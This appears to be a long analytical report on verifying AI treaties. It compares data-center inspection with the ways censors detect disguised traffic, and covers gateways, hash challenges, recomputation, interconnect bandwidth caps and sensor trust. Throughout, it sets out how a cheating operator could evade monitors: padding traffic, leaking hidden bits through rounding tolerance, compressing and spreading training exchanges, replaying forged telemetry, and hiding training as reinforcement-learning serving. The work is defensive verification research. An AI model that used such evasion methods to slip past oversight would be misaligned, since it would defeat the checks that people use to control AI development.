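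Another tool, StegoTorus, imitated a web server, but its handling of errors exposed it. Houmansadr and colleagues sent it nine kinds of request, some deliberately faulty. When they asked for a page that did not exist, a real server returned a "not found" error, but StegoTorus reported success. It did not respond to several other requests.

"The Parrot Is Dead" concludes that an imitator must reproduce every observable detail of a particular program, including its bugs, while a censor needs to find only a few mistakes. A partial imitation can be worse than none, because ordinary Tor traffic may be harder to recognize than a fake Skype call that doesn't behave like any real version of Skype.

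An operator who imitates serving would face similar demands. Internal traffic and power use should rise when customers send more requests, and when a server fails, the others should take over its work. If the treaty allowed it, an inspector could send a burst of requests or briefly slow the traffic on one cable, then check whether the rest of the facility reacted as expected. The inspector would be testing how different measurements change together, which is harder to fake than any single measurement.

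An important weakness of the comparison is that anyone can run Skype and record how it behaves, while an operator's serving software is usually private. The inspector may have no genuine example except the one the operator supplies, so an odd reaction could come from a bad imitation or from genuine but unusual software. The recordings Scher and Thiergart propose would help, provided the inspector can trust the code behind them. The people evading censors also had far smaller budgets than a state, so their mistakes are limited evidence of what a state would get wrong.

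### Running the permitted activity for real

Houmansadr and colleagues recommended that developers stop imitating permitted programs and instead run them with the forbidden data hidden inside. In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a message to a Tor mailing list, Kadianakis (2013) wrote that their study had made him more doubtful that anyone could imitate a complicated program without using the program itself. He began to consider tools built around a real browser and a real web server.

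A data-center operator can follow this advice easily. The operator may already have real customers, and can serve them on some chips while training on others. The requests, replies and errors on the external link are then genuine, and the facility responds correctly to an inspector's requests. The operator can't train on the chips used for serving, but no longer has to fake the many details that expose an imitation.

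Running a real program did not fully protect people evading censors. Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper's *Cover Your ACKs* showed that even a perfect copy of the permitted traffic can leave the hidden communication open to detection or disruption. The evasion tool FreeWave sent data through genuine Skype voice calls, but Sun and Shmatikov's *Differential Degradation Vulnerabilities in Censorship Circumvention Systems* (2024) recounts that censors could still identify it because the calls contained no speech.

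Protozoa, a later tool, runs a complete video-call program and replaces the encoded video with hidden data. The packets keep the sizes and timing of a real video call, so traffic analysis cannot distinguish the two. Sun and Shmatikov showed that a censor could still block it without knowing which calls were disguised. A video call can tolerate some lost packets, but web browsing needs all its data to arrive, so a censor who drops carefully chosen packets from every call can make the hidden browsing unusable while causing little trouble for ordinary callers.

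Protozoa sends its hidden data inside the call, in the same packets as the cover traffic. Training cannot hide inside customers' requests this way, because it needs its own chips and its own communication between them. Serving real customers therefore gives the operator excellent cover on the external link but does not remove the evidence of training on the interconnect.

The bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart favor relies on a similar difference in needs. The inspector would allow fast connections within groups of about 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. In their example, based on the largest Llama 3.1 model, ordinary training sends about 131 gigabytes per second each way between a group and the rest of the system, while serving text needs only about 85 kilobytes per second. If training traffic were cut 10,000-fold, as may be possible, training would still need about 13 megabytes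 per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second would leave enough room for serving text but make this reduced-traffic training about 100 times slower.

The inspector would have to confirm that no hidden connection bypassed the limit, but would not have to recognize a disguise. The limit might also prevent some permitted work, such as generating images or video. The operator's freedom to change the activity remains a problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may one day spend most of their training budget on using existing models to generate data for new ones. That work is a form of serving, so a limit designed to allow serving might do little to slow it.

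## The view that the inspector should demand explanations, not guess from patterns

A bandwidth limit relies on the power to set rules for the other side's traffic, which no web eavesdropper has. Some researchers would go further and have a treaty oblige operators to account for everything a data center sends. A Tor eavesdropper has to guess what the traffic is because the user owes them no explanation, but under this rule the inspector would not have to decide whether the traffic looks like training. Any bytes the operator could not explain would be a breach, whatever they contained.

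Requiring the operator to explain every byte would remove most of the value of padding, because the operator would have to explain dummy packets too. Random filler has no explanation unless the operator can show how it was generated.

Cankaya describes the aim as making sure that all observed traffic is "accounted for" by the declared work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a stricter standard, under which almost everything that leaves a monitored group of servers should be "fully explainable", so that someone else could compute it again from what went in. In this check, called recomputation, trusted machines rerun recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded output. Running a customer's question through the same model with the same settings should produce the same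 answer, so the outputs would not match if the operator had sent out part of a secretly trained model disguised as an answer.

### A gateway on the external link

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a device that would collect the evidence for such checks. It sits on the external link, just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption that protects traffic on the internet. All traffic in and out has to pass through such a device.

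The gateway first cleans each packet's header, which holds addresses and other delivery information. Senders can choose some header values freely and could use them to pass a message. The gateway overwrites these values with random numbers, sets unused padding bits to zero and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right customer. Fixed values would also stop the messages, but they would make connections easier for outsiders to hijack.

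The operator and the inspector generate the random numbers together, because either one could hide messages in numbers it chose alone. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two by writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. Neither party can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

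The gateway then holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message. BuFLO does much the same for a web user. On this link, the inspector's own system therefore destroys the timing patterns a fingerprinting classifier would need.

The gateway also computes a hash of the packets' contents, a short number that changes if the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the contents. When the inspector later challenges a hash, the operator must produce contents that match it and so cannot substitute a more innocent version.

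One hash can cover many packets. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and two replies to customers take up 120 and 70 packets. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 packets of the second. If the inspector challenges that hash, the operator has to supply both customers' requests and the matching parts of both replies, and the recomputed packets must give the same hash.

The operator also needs protection, because the inspector's equipment handles unencrypted data. A passive splitter, which copies the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator everything the inspector receives. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, so the inspector's device cannot signal through delays. The inspector uses another splitter to check that the operator has not altered the hashes, so neither side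 has to trust a processor the other supplied.

Hashes can still reveal very short messages. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical model has only about 200,000 of them, so an inspector could hash every token and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by sending at least ten tokens together or by covering many packets with each hash.

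They estimate that an operator with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes every token travels separately in about 200 bytes of formatting.

### How many records to check

The inspector does not have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, the chance that all k are sound is (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

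1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the size of the data center, provided the inspector chooses at random and recognizes a false record when checking it.

| Random challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | One in a million false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
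| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,200 | More than 99.9% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 1% |

The last column matters because a cheater may need very few false records. A large model might occupy one terabyte, which is less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes that the data center could send in a year. If the operator exported the model once, disguised as ordinary replies, the inspector would need about 3.8 million random challenges to have a 95% chance of catching the export.

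That number may be manageable, since Cankaya expects automated checks to screen millions of workloads a day. More compact formatting would also help, because the stolen model would then make up a larger share of the traffic. If formatting and compression cut the ordinary traffic to a hundredth of its size, about 38,000 challenges would be enough.

A state that wants to keep its cheating secret also has to consider what happens if it is caught once. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", who cheats only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the harm that would follow. The inspector can challenge the records for as long as the treaty requires the operator to keep them, so the risk continues after the export.

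### Running the work again

The challenged records contain customers' messages and the operator's secrets, so the inspector cannot simply take them away. A computing facility that all sides trust could rerun the recorded work, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

Cankaya's draft avoids the need for shared trust by using at least three small computer clusters inside the operator's data center. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the third. All three receive the same records and rerun the work, and no result leaves unless they agree. If a cluster needs fast AI chips that its owner does not fully trust, a simpler computer gives those chips the inputs but withholds the answer the operator claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just copy it.

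Three kinds of failure can follow. If the operator cannot produce contents that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, they release nothing and the parties investigate.

Accounting for traffic therefore does not eliminate false alarms. Cankaya points out that an inspector cannot tell from a mismatch whether it came from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A state would soon wreck the treaty if it treated every mismatch as a violation, but it could not accept every excuse without helping cheaters hide. The parties would have to measure how often honest faults occur and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

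Exact recomputation is also difficult. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change the next token. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, the operator can use that tolerance to hide information in answers that look genuine.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing checks allow about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, with every record passing the check. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the operator controls all the output, but the leak is by far the largest they find in their design.

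The tolerance would be unnecessary if reruns matched exactly. Cankaya argues that they can if the operator records the chip type, the model's weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during serving. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a small model, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding, but has not yet made the software efficient.

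### What can get around the gateway

The gateway is useful only if traffic cannot bypass it, so somebody has to watch the building, check who enters, inspect the equipment and look for hidden transmitters. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, filters, sensors and jammers would cost about 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the servers they protect, not counting guards and inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week survey, and nobody has built a prototype.

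The survey aims to limit secret communication to a few kilobits per second, because stopping it entirely would cost far more. At five kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But a page of text would take about five seconds, so the limit protects much better against someone stealing a model than against someone secretly using one.

The gateway also does little to control what enters. Customers can write anything in a request, so the operator could hide instructions or data in messages that appear to come from customers. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a device might rewrite requests while preserving their meaning, but this could make the answers worse, and they leave the idea to later work.

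The gateway's most important limit is that it is meant to stop a hidden model from leaving, not to prevent its training. The operator could keep the finished model inside the building and wait for a chance to remove or use it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could fill most of a cluster's memory with their own data and check that it is there, which would leave less room for a hidden model.

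Inspectors could also ask whether the declared work leaves enough computing time for a violation. In Scher and Thiergart's version, called compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and inspectors check a sample of the entries. If the operator can account for nearly every chip-hour, too little computing time is left for a large secret run.

The explanations would have to cover very nearly all of the chips' time, though. If the operator of a data center with 100,000 chips explains 90% of their time, 21.6 million chip-hours are still unexplained after 90 days. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 54-day period in which Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which comes to about 21.2 million chip-hours. Serving a model often leaves chips partly idle, so inspectors would need to know how hard the chips were working as well as which answers they produced.

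Recording the interconnect would give more direct evidence of hidden training than recording the external link, but the interconnect carries far more data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single monitoring point could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the inspector would have to record random samples. Cankaya estimates that monitoring equipment for the interconnect would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center, compared with less than 0.01% for the external link.

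### Simmons and the warden

The gateway's main ideas come from work on nuclear treaties. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. The Soviets needed each silo's report to carry a digital signature that the Americans could not forge.

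According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would have combined a missile sensor with Soviet-built cryptographic equipment. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that the signatures could carry a hidden message, because if several signatures are valid for the same report, the choice between them can convey information. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify one of 1,000 silos.

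The United States never used the scheme, apparently because moving missiles between silos would have cost too much. Some details are uncertain, including which missile and treaty were involved. But the weakness was real in principle, and in this case the inspecting side could have exploited it to learn more than the agreement allowed. The gateway design includes similar protection for the operator, who checks everything the inspector's device sends.

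Simmons later described the general problem using two prisoners planning an escape. A warden carries and reads their messages, so the prisoners must hide their plan inside innocent-looking text. A warden who only reads the messages may miss the plan, but one who also rewrites them can destroy it without finding it. Cankaya and colleagues trace such "active wardens" to Simmons's work and note that engineers have since built them in software and on network switches.

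Simmons also worked on making treaty data credible to both sides. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a chain of authentication steps in which each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging the data undetected would require all the parties to collude. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a suitable measuring system already existed and considered only tampering with its data. The gateway's hashes have the same limitation. They show that nobody has changed a record since the device captured it, but not that all the traffic went through the device.

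### When arms-control treaties restricted concealment

Two nuclear treaties show how a rule against concealment can work. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. The side running the test uses this data, and a rival who intercepts it can check whether the missile complies with a treaty, unless the data is encrypted.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed *SALT II* in 1979 but never brought it into force. The treaty prohibited "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring equipment, such as satellites and listening posts. *Verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates the first use of "national technical means" in a treaty to 1972. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification.

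States could easily disagree about when the exception applies. A state that receives encrypted telemetry cannot read the missing measurements, so it cannot easily prove that they were necessary. A treaty that let AI operators pad their traffic unless the padding impeded inspection would create the same difficulty.

The *START I Treaty*, signed in 1991, replaced this judgment with a clearer rule. The country testing a missile had to broadcast all its telemetry and could not encrypt it, jam it, transmit it in a narrow beam or store it in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, it also had to hand over recordings and the data needed to analyze them. Each side could still encrypt measurements or store them in a capsule on up to eleven test flights a year, and a flight on which it did both counted twice.

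Under START I, encrypting broadcasts beyond a quota was itself a violation, so an inspector did not have to work out what an encrypted broadcast contained. Treating unexplained bytes as a breach follows the same principle. Such a rule can still leave room for secrets, as the quota did. An AI treaty might similarly allow a small, fixed amount of unexplained traffic, as long as it was too little to carry a useful model.

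START I was in force for 15 years, until December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its successor, New START, had a narrower rule on encrypting telemetry. The text published by the U.S. government bans encryption only for launches whose telemetry a party intends to consider sharing.

START I is an imperfect precedent. Missile tests are rare and conspicuous, while a data center sends traffic all day, much of it belonging to customers with their own claim to privacy. START I also let the country running a test choose what to measure, so even full disclosure had limits. In one respect, though, the gateway would require less disclosure. Under START I, two hostile nuclear powers agreed to exchange the measurements themselves, while the gateway would give the inspector only hashes and the results of checks.

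### If states refuse

The obvious objection is that few states would accept all this. Inspectors would place equipment inside some of the country's most valuable buildings and might take servers apart without warning, and guards would monitor everyone who entered. MIRI's survey estimates that destroying ten racks to examine them would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Governments have raised similar objections before. According to SIPRI, the early Soviet position was that attempts to verify military activities without disarmament were "tantamount to espionage". An AI data center is at least as sensitive as many military sites, because it may hold a country's best models and its companies' and citizens' data. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaking from the computers that rerun the work could matter.

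The Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspections. START I let each side visit declared sites, count the warheads on selected missiles, monitor some facilities continuously and inspect places where it suspected secret assembly. States may therefore grant a great deal of access when they want the same access to a rival. But START I is only modest evidence that states would accept the full gateway system, because it covered missiles, bombers and their supporting sites, not computers on which much of the civilian economy might depend.

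Pattern analysis would still be useful, though its role would depend on how much access states allowed. If they kept inspectors out entirely, measurements from outside would be almost the only technical evidence about a known data center. An inspector could cite a suspicious pattern as grounds for requesting a visit or an explanation, but not as proof of a violation.

If states accepted the gateway but nothing on the interconnect, the gateway would make it hard to export a hidden model, and analyzing patterns in power use or internal activity might reveal its training. Cankaya and colleagues say the gateway needs separate checks on how the chips are being used.

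Even with full access, patterns could help the inspector decide which records to challenge. Suppose the inspector uses power measurements to pick out 1% of records, and that group contains half of all the false ones. False records are then 50 times as common in the group as in the whole collection. The 3.8 million random challenges needed to catch a single export of a one-terabyte model would fall to about 76,000. A mistaken flag would only mean some extra recomputation for an honest operator, so the inspector could use a classifier that is far too unreliable to support an accusation.

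## What padding can hide, and what it costs

Traffic patterns are useful to an inspector only if padding cannot erase them, whether they serve as the main evidence or only help decide which records to challenge. Padding can only add traffic to a link, so how much it helps a cheater depends on which link the inspector watches.

On the external link, a cheater only needs to add traffic. A data center that has switched from serving to training receives fewer requests and sends fewer replies, and dummy traffic can fill the gap. On the interconnect, training produces more traffic than serving, and padding can't remove the excess. The cheater could only pad the traffic during serving, so that honest work looks as busy as training. A treaty can prevent this by capping the traffic between groups of chips.

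### Faking customers on the external link

Text takes up very little bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, and that a token takes about two bytes. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce:

100,000 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 billion bytes per second

That is 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s). One of the fast cables that connect AI chips carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. Formatting can make each token much larger, but four such cables would be enough even at 200 bytes per token, the pessimistic figure in the gateway design. A few ordinary servers could generate and encrypt 2 GB/s of random bytes, leaving all the AI chips free for training.

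Faking traffic is harder when an inspector can check the content, because the operator must then use chips needed for training to produce real answers from the declared model. An operator who moves 90% of the chips to training can produce only 0.2 GB/s of real answers. The other 1.8 GB/s has to be filler or text from a source that uses less compute, such as a much smaller model. An inspector who sees only the volume of encrypted data cannot detect this, but one who recomputes a random sample of the traffic would find that about nine-tenths of it does not match the declared model's output.

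The operator could also skip the padding and declare that demand is low. The external link would then carry little traffic, consistent with the declaration, and the inspector would have to ask what the supposedly idle chips were doing.

### A speed limit on the interconnect

A cap on interconnect bandwidth makes padding self-defeating, because dummy packets use up the same small allowance as real ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, which would let them serve models but not train them. It qualifies this claim with the condition "using the algorithms of 2025".

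In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of this idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, connected by an ordinary Ethernet link. Software on each server counted the bytes passing between them. In their main comparison, training sustained about 1 GB/s, while serving averaged about 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s), roughly 100,000 times less. Other training runs reached 2 to 3 GB/s. Image generation produced the heaviest serving traffic, with peaks of about 700 kB/s. Video generation produced less because each clip took so long to compute.

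Researchers set a traffic alarm at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method. Each server trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the alarm easily detected.

A cheater could try to smooth out the bursts. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run would have taken about 80 minutes to move its 10 terabytes. Spreading 100 gigabytes evenly over the same period gives about 20 MB/s, still 20 times the alarm level. If the link could carry only 1 MB/s, the exchanges would take about 28 hours. But the 100-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart consider possible would reduce the average to 0.2 MB/s, putting this small run below the alarm level. Larger models are harder to hide because the amount exchanged grows with the number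 of weights. Even with that compression, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would need 13 MB/s.

The prototype was far from a working treaty device. The monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". It took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could try to fit bursts between readings, although a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour would limit this. The trained models were small, and the served text model fitted on one server. The threshold may also be too low for modern equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 current chips serving at full speed would need 1.4 MB/s, so the inspector would have to raise the threshold or the operator would have to compress the text.

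Loading a model onto the chips at a practical speed also exceeds the limit. At the 125 kB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest for each group of 128 chips, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days. They would therefore allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these periods to combine training results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the model to a server the inspector trusts, which would check it before sending it on. If the fast connection also carried data only inward, the chips could not use it to send out their results.

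### Honest serving can be heavy too

Many commercial operators now use separate machines to read prompts and write replies, but the prototype did not. Operators separate the two steps because reading the whole prompt needs mostly computing power, while writing the reply one token at a time needs fast memory. *ARK* (2026) lists the service behind the Kimi chatbot among its examples. The machine that reads the prompt has to send its intermediate results, called the KV cache, to the machine that writes the reply.

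These transfers can be very large. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports benchmarks on groups of eight chips reading prompts of about 32,000 tokens. With one conventional model, a group produced about 7.5 GB/s of intermediate results, more than any training run in the prototype. Newer models that store less about each prompt produced between 0.3 and 1 GB/s. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that in a week of production records from one application at Alibaba, the transfers typically took slightly longer than reading the prompts.

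The table compares these benchmarks with the prototype's training runs and with Scher and Thiergart's estimates for groups of 128 chips.

| Activity | Chips in the group | Traffic across the group's boundary | Traffic per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 405 billion parameters | 128 | 131 GB/s each way | 1 GB/s |
| Ordinary training in the prototype | 2 | 1–3 GB/s | 0.5–1.5 GB/s |
| Split serving, conventional model | 8 | 7.5 GB/s | 0.9 GB/s |
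| Split serving, newer models | 8 | 0.3–1 GB/s | 40–130 MB/s |
| Low-communication training, 405 billion parameters | 128 | 13 MB/s each way | 0.1 MB/s |
| Text serving that stays within the group | 128 | 85 kB/s | 0.7 kB/s |
| Suggested limit | 128 | 125 kB/s each way | 1 kB/s |

Split serving uses some chips to read prompts and others to write responses. With a conventional model and long prompts, each chip that reads prompts can send roughly as much data as a chip in ordinary training. An inspector who relied on volume alone could therefore mistake honest serving for training, and a cheater could plausibly explain heavy training traffic as serving. The direction of traffic may help to separate the two, because split serving sends intermediate results from the reading chips to the writing chips, while training sends gradients both ways.

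A cap removes that explanation if the operator can keep both stages inside one group, where fast connections are still allowed. The benchmarks used groups of eight chips, which would fit easily into a group of 128. But honest operators would lose some flexibility. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that placing the two stages in separate clusters, each with chips suited to its stage, handles about 15% more requests for the same money.

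### Chip time and calendar time

A state training a secret model is short of chip time and calendar time. It does not face a Tor user's limits on network delay and donated bandwidth, and sending 2 GB/s of fake replies costs very little compared with 100,000 AI chips.

A state that is short of chip time can often buy more chips. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, for example, the disguise that best hid training from a power meter required 93% more computing. With that disguise, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips, or 90 days on nearly twice as many.

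Extra chips help much less against a bandwidth cap. When groups of chips train copies of a model and combine their results, each group has to send and receive a full set of updates, however many groups take part. For the 405-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed set is 812 gigabytes and would take 75 days to send at the suggested limit. Compressing it 100-fold would cut this to about 18 hours, but a thousand such exchanges would still take two years.

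The operator could instead split the layers of one large model among the groups, which would then pass along intermediate results for each token instead of exchanging full sets of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that this method could process at most 12.5 tokens per second under their limit. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.1.

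A cheater's best remaining option is to combine results less often. Llama 3.1 took about six seconds per training step, so an 18-hour exchange takes as long as roughly 10,000 steps. If copies of the model could train separately for that long without harming the final model, they could keep training during each exchange, and the cap would hardly slow them.

Published results are mostly far from that point. Scher and Thiergart cite one experiment in which training for 500 steps between synchronizations did little harm to a model with 150 million parameters, and another in which 125 steps slightly harmed a model with 1.1 billion. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps. Their method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters while using about a hundredth of the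 bandwidth.

Some of their other findings would help a cheater. The groups don't wait for one another, and each sends a small part of the model at every step, so the traffic lacks the shared rhythm and large bursts that made DiLoCo detectable in the prototype. A cap would still slow this traffic, but a pattern detector would have less to find. Douillard and colleagues also report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

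Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, thinks much longer gaps are plausible. Clymer cites a study that trained separate specialist models for about 10,000 chip-hours each before merging them. On servers with 100 chips, that would mean merging every four days, or about every 56,000 steps at Llama's pace, well past the point where the cap would stop working. But merging specialists may not produce the same abilities as training one large model, and Clymer cites no test at the scale a treaty would restrict.

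### What months of observation add

An inspector can monitor a large training run for months, whereas an eavesdropper gets only a few seconds of traffic from a page load. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings to show that longer observation helps detect disguised training. Their most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but many of these windows still contained weak evidence. A test that added up this evidence caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

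But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would miss those runs however long it continued. Whether a run escaped detection depended partly on its natural rhythm, which an operator might be able to choose. Network traffic could give different percentages, but the simulation shows that most of the benefit can come in the first day. After that, an inspector may learn more from a different kind of measurement than from continuing the same one for another month.

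Padding for months also gives the operator more to get right than padding a web page, which has no history to match. The fake customers' traffic has to follow daily and weekly cycles, react to outages and match outside evidence such as payments and the number of people using the company's products.

A cheater can also use those months to move data slowly. At 125 kB/s, a group can send about 970 gigabytes in 90 days, enough for one full copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training exchanges nearly that much every six seconds, but it could be plenty for a method that needs only occasional updates.

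### Reinforcement learning looks like serving

The contrast between training and serving is clearest in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model uses ordinary inference to attempt many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

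Generating these attempts takes up much of the time and computing used in training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it took 49% of the time in each training step for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 58% when the responses included longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% of computing resources for responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and *BatchGen* (2026) reports 60% to 80% of training time.

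The chips that generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients. They send out text and receive new weights from the chips that calculate the updates. The weights are by far the larger transfer, but *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shrinks it by sending only the changes, in compressed form. Most changes in a single update are so small that they disappear when the system rounds the weights to the 16-bit numbers used for generation. In the paper's main tests, only about 0.6% to 0.7% of the rounded weights changed each time, and the transfer shrank by a factor of about 60 to 100.

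A strict cap would still slow these updates. A full copy of a 671-billion-parameter model is about 1.3 terabytes. A 100-fold reduction leaves about 13 gigabytes, which would take 30 hours to send at 125 kB/s. Clymer says current systems send new weights every few minutes, but thinks a delay of a few hours would probably do little harm. Nobody has established the effect of waiting more than a day.

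Calculating the updates also requires fast communication, and a group of 128 chips could do only a small part of that work for a data center with 100,000. The cheater could calculate the updates at a smaller, undeclared site and use the inspected data center only to generate attempts. Clymer argues that limits on communication might then barely slow the training, partly because developers can learn from a small selection of the most informative attempts. The traffic between groups at the inspected site would look like serving because the chips would be serving a model. The operator would need no padding there, and the inspector would have to find out which model was running and what happened to its output.

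Other outside measurements may lose their value for the same reason. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. An inspector who expects training to use more of a chip's capacity than this could therefore miss reinforcement learning.

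Reinforcement learning needs an existing model to start from, so a cap that blocks pre-training would still stop a state from building a large new model. But a state that already has a strong model could improve it a great deal. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models to reinforcement learning and other work done after pre-training on the same underlying model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that the line between training and inference will stop being a reliable basis for regulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their mechanism may not work against reinforcement learning, which they did not test. They also left out methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

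### Measurements that would settle the question

Measurements on four chips cannot show whether a cap would work in a data center with 100,000. A cooperative operator could record the traffic between groups of chips in a large serving cluster for several weeks, covering split serving, model loading and image generation. The operator would then need to rearrange the work to keep as much traffic as possible inside each group, and measure again. Peak traffic would matter more than the average, because a cap that interrupts legitimate work at busy times is unlikely to last.

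Researchers would also have to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters under a real cap. They could lengthen the time between exchanges from 500 steps toward 10,000 to find the point at which the final model gets noticeably worse. In a separate experiment, they could apply reinforcement learning to a strong existing model, deliver new weights only once a day, and measure how quickly the model improves.

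Sarbakysh and Moskvin's first priority is more realistic hardware, followed by deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor. They also want a search for the worst cases, in which honest serving needs unusually heavy traffic or dangerous training needs very little. If honest serving fits under a limit that makes every dangerous kind of training many times slower, the operator gains almost nothing by padding the interconnect. If it doesn't, no speed limit can separate the two activities, and the inspector will need evidence of what the chips computed.

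## What the inspector can measure and trust

A web eavesdropper records traffic on its own equipment, so the user can disguise the packets but cannot change the recording. A better position, such as running a Tor guard relay, only helps the eavesdropper. An inspector at a data center often faces a trade-off between more access and trustworthy data, because the most detailed measurements come from inside the chips, where the operator's own software reports them.

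Training leaves only weak traces on a facility's external link, such as occasional data downloads. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an operator can remove even those by cutting the training network off from the outside. The inspector therefore needs sensors inside the facility, and it matters who controls them.

### Readings that the operator can forge

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings from a chip's built-in sensors. Even high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in log that would reveal tampering.

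Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running something else. A better classifier would not help, because the replayed readings would be genuine records of permitted work.

Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector relies on such readings, list three protections it would need. The readings must reach the monitoring software by a route the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from reusing old readings. The monitoring software must prove that nobody has replaced it with a more permissive version. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware this requires do not yet exist.

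An inspector could instead send the chip tasks at random times and measure how long it takes to answer. A chip busy with other work should take longer. Monfared and colleagues tested several kinds of task, including large matrix multiplications, calculations that must run one step at a time, and checks of whether data is really in the chip's memory. They present the timings as indicators, not proof. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy, but doesn't show whether it is training or serving a model.

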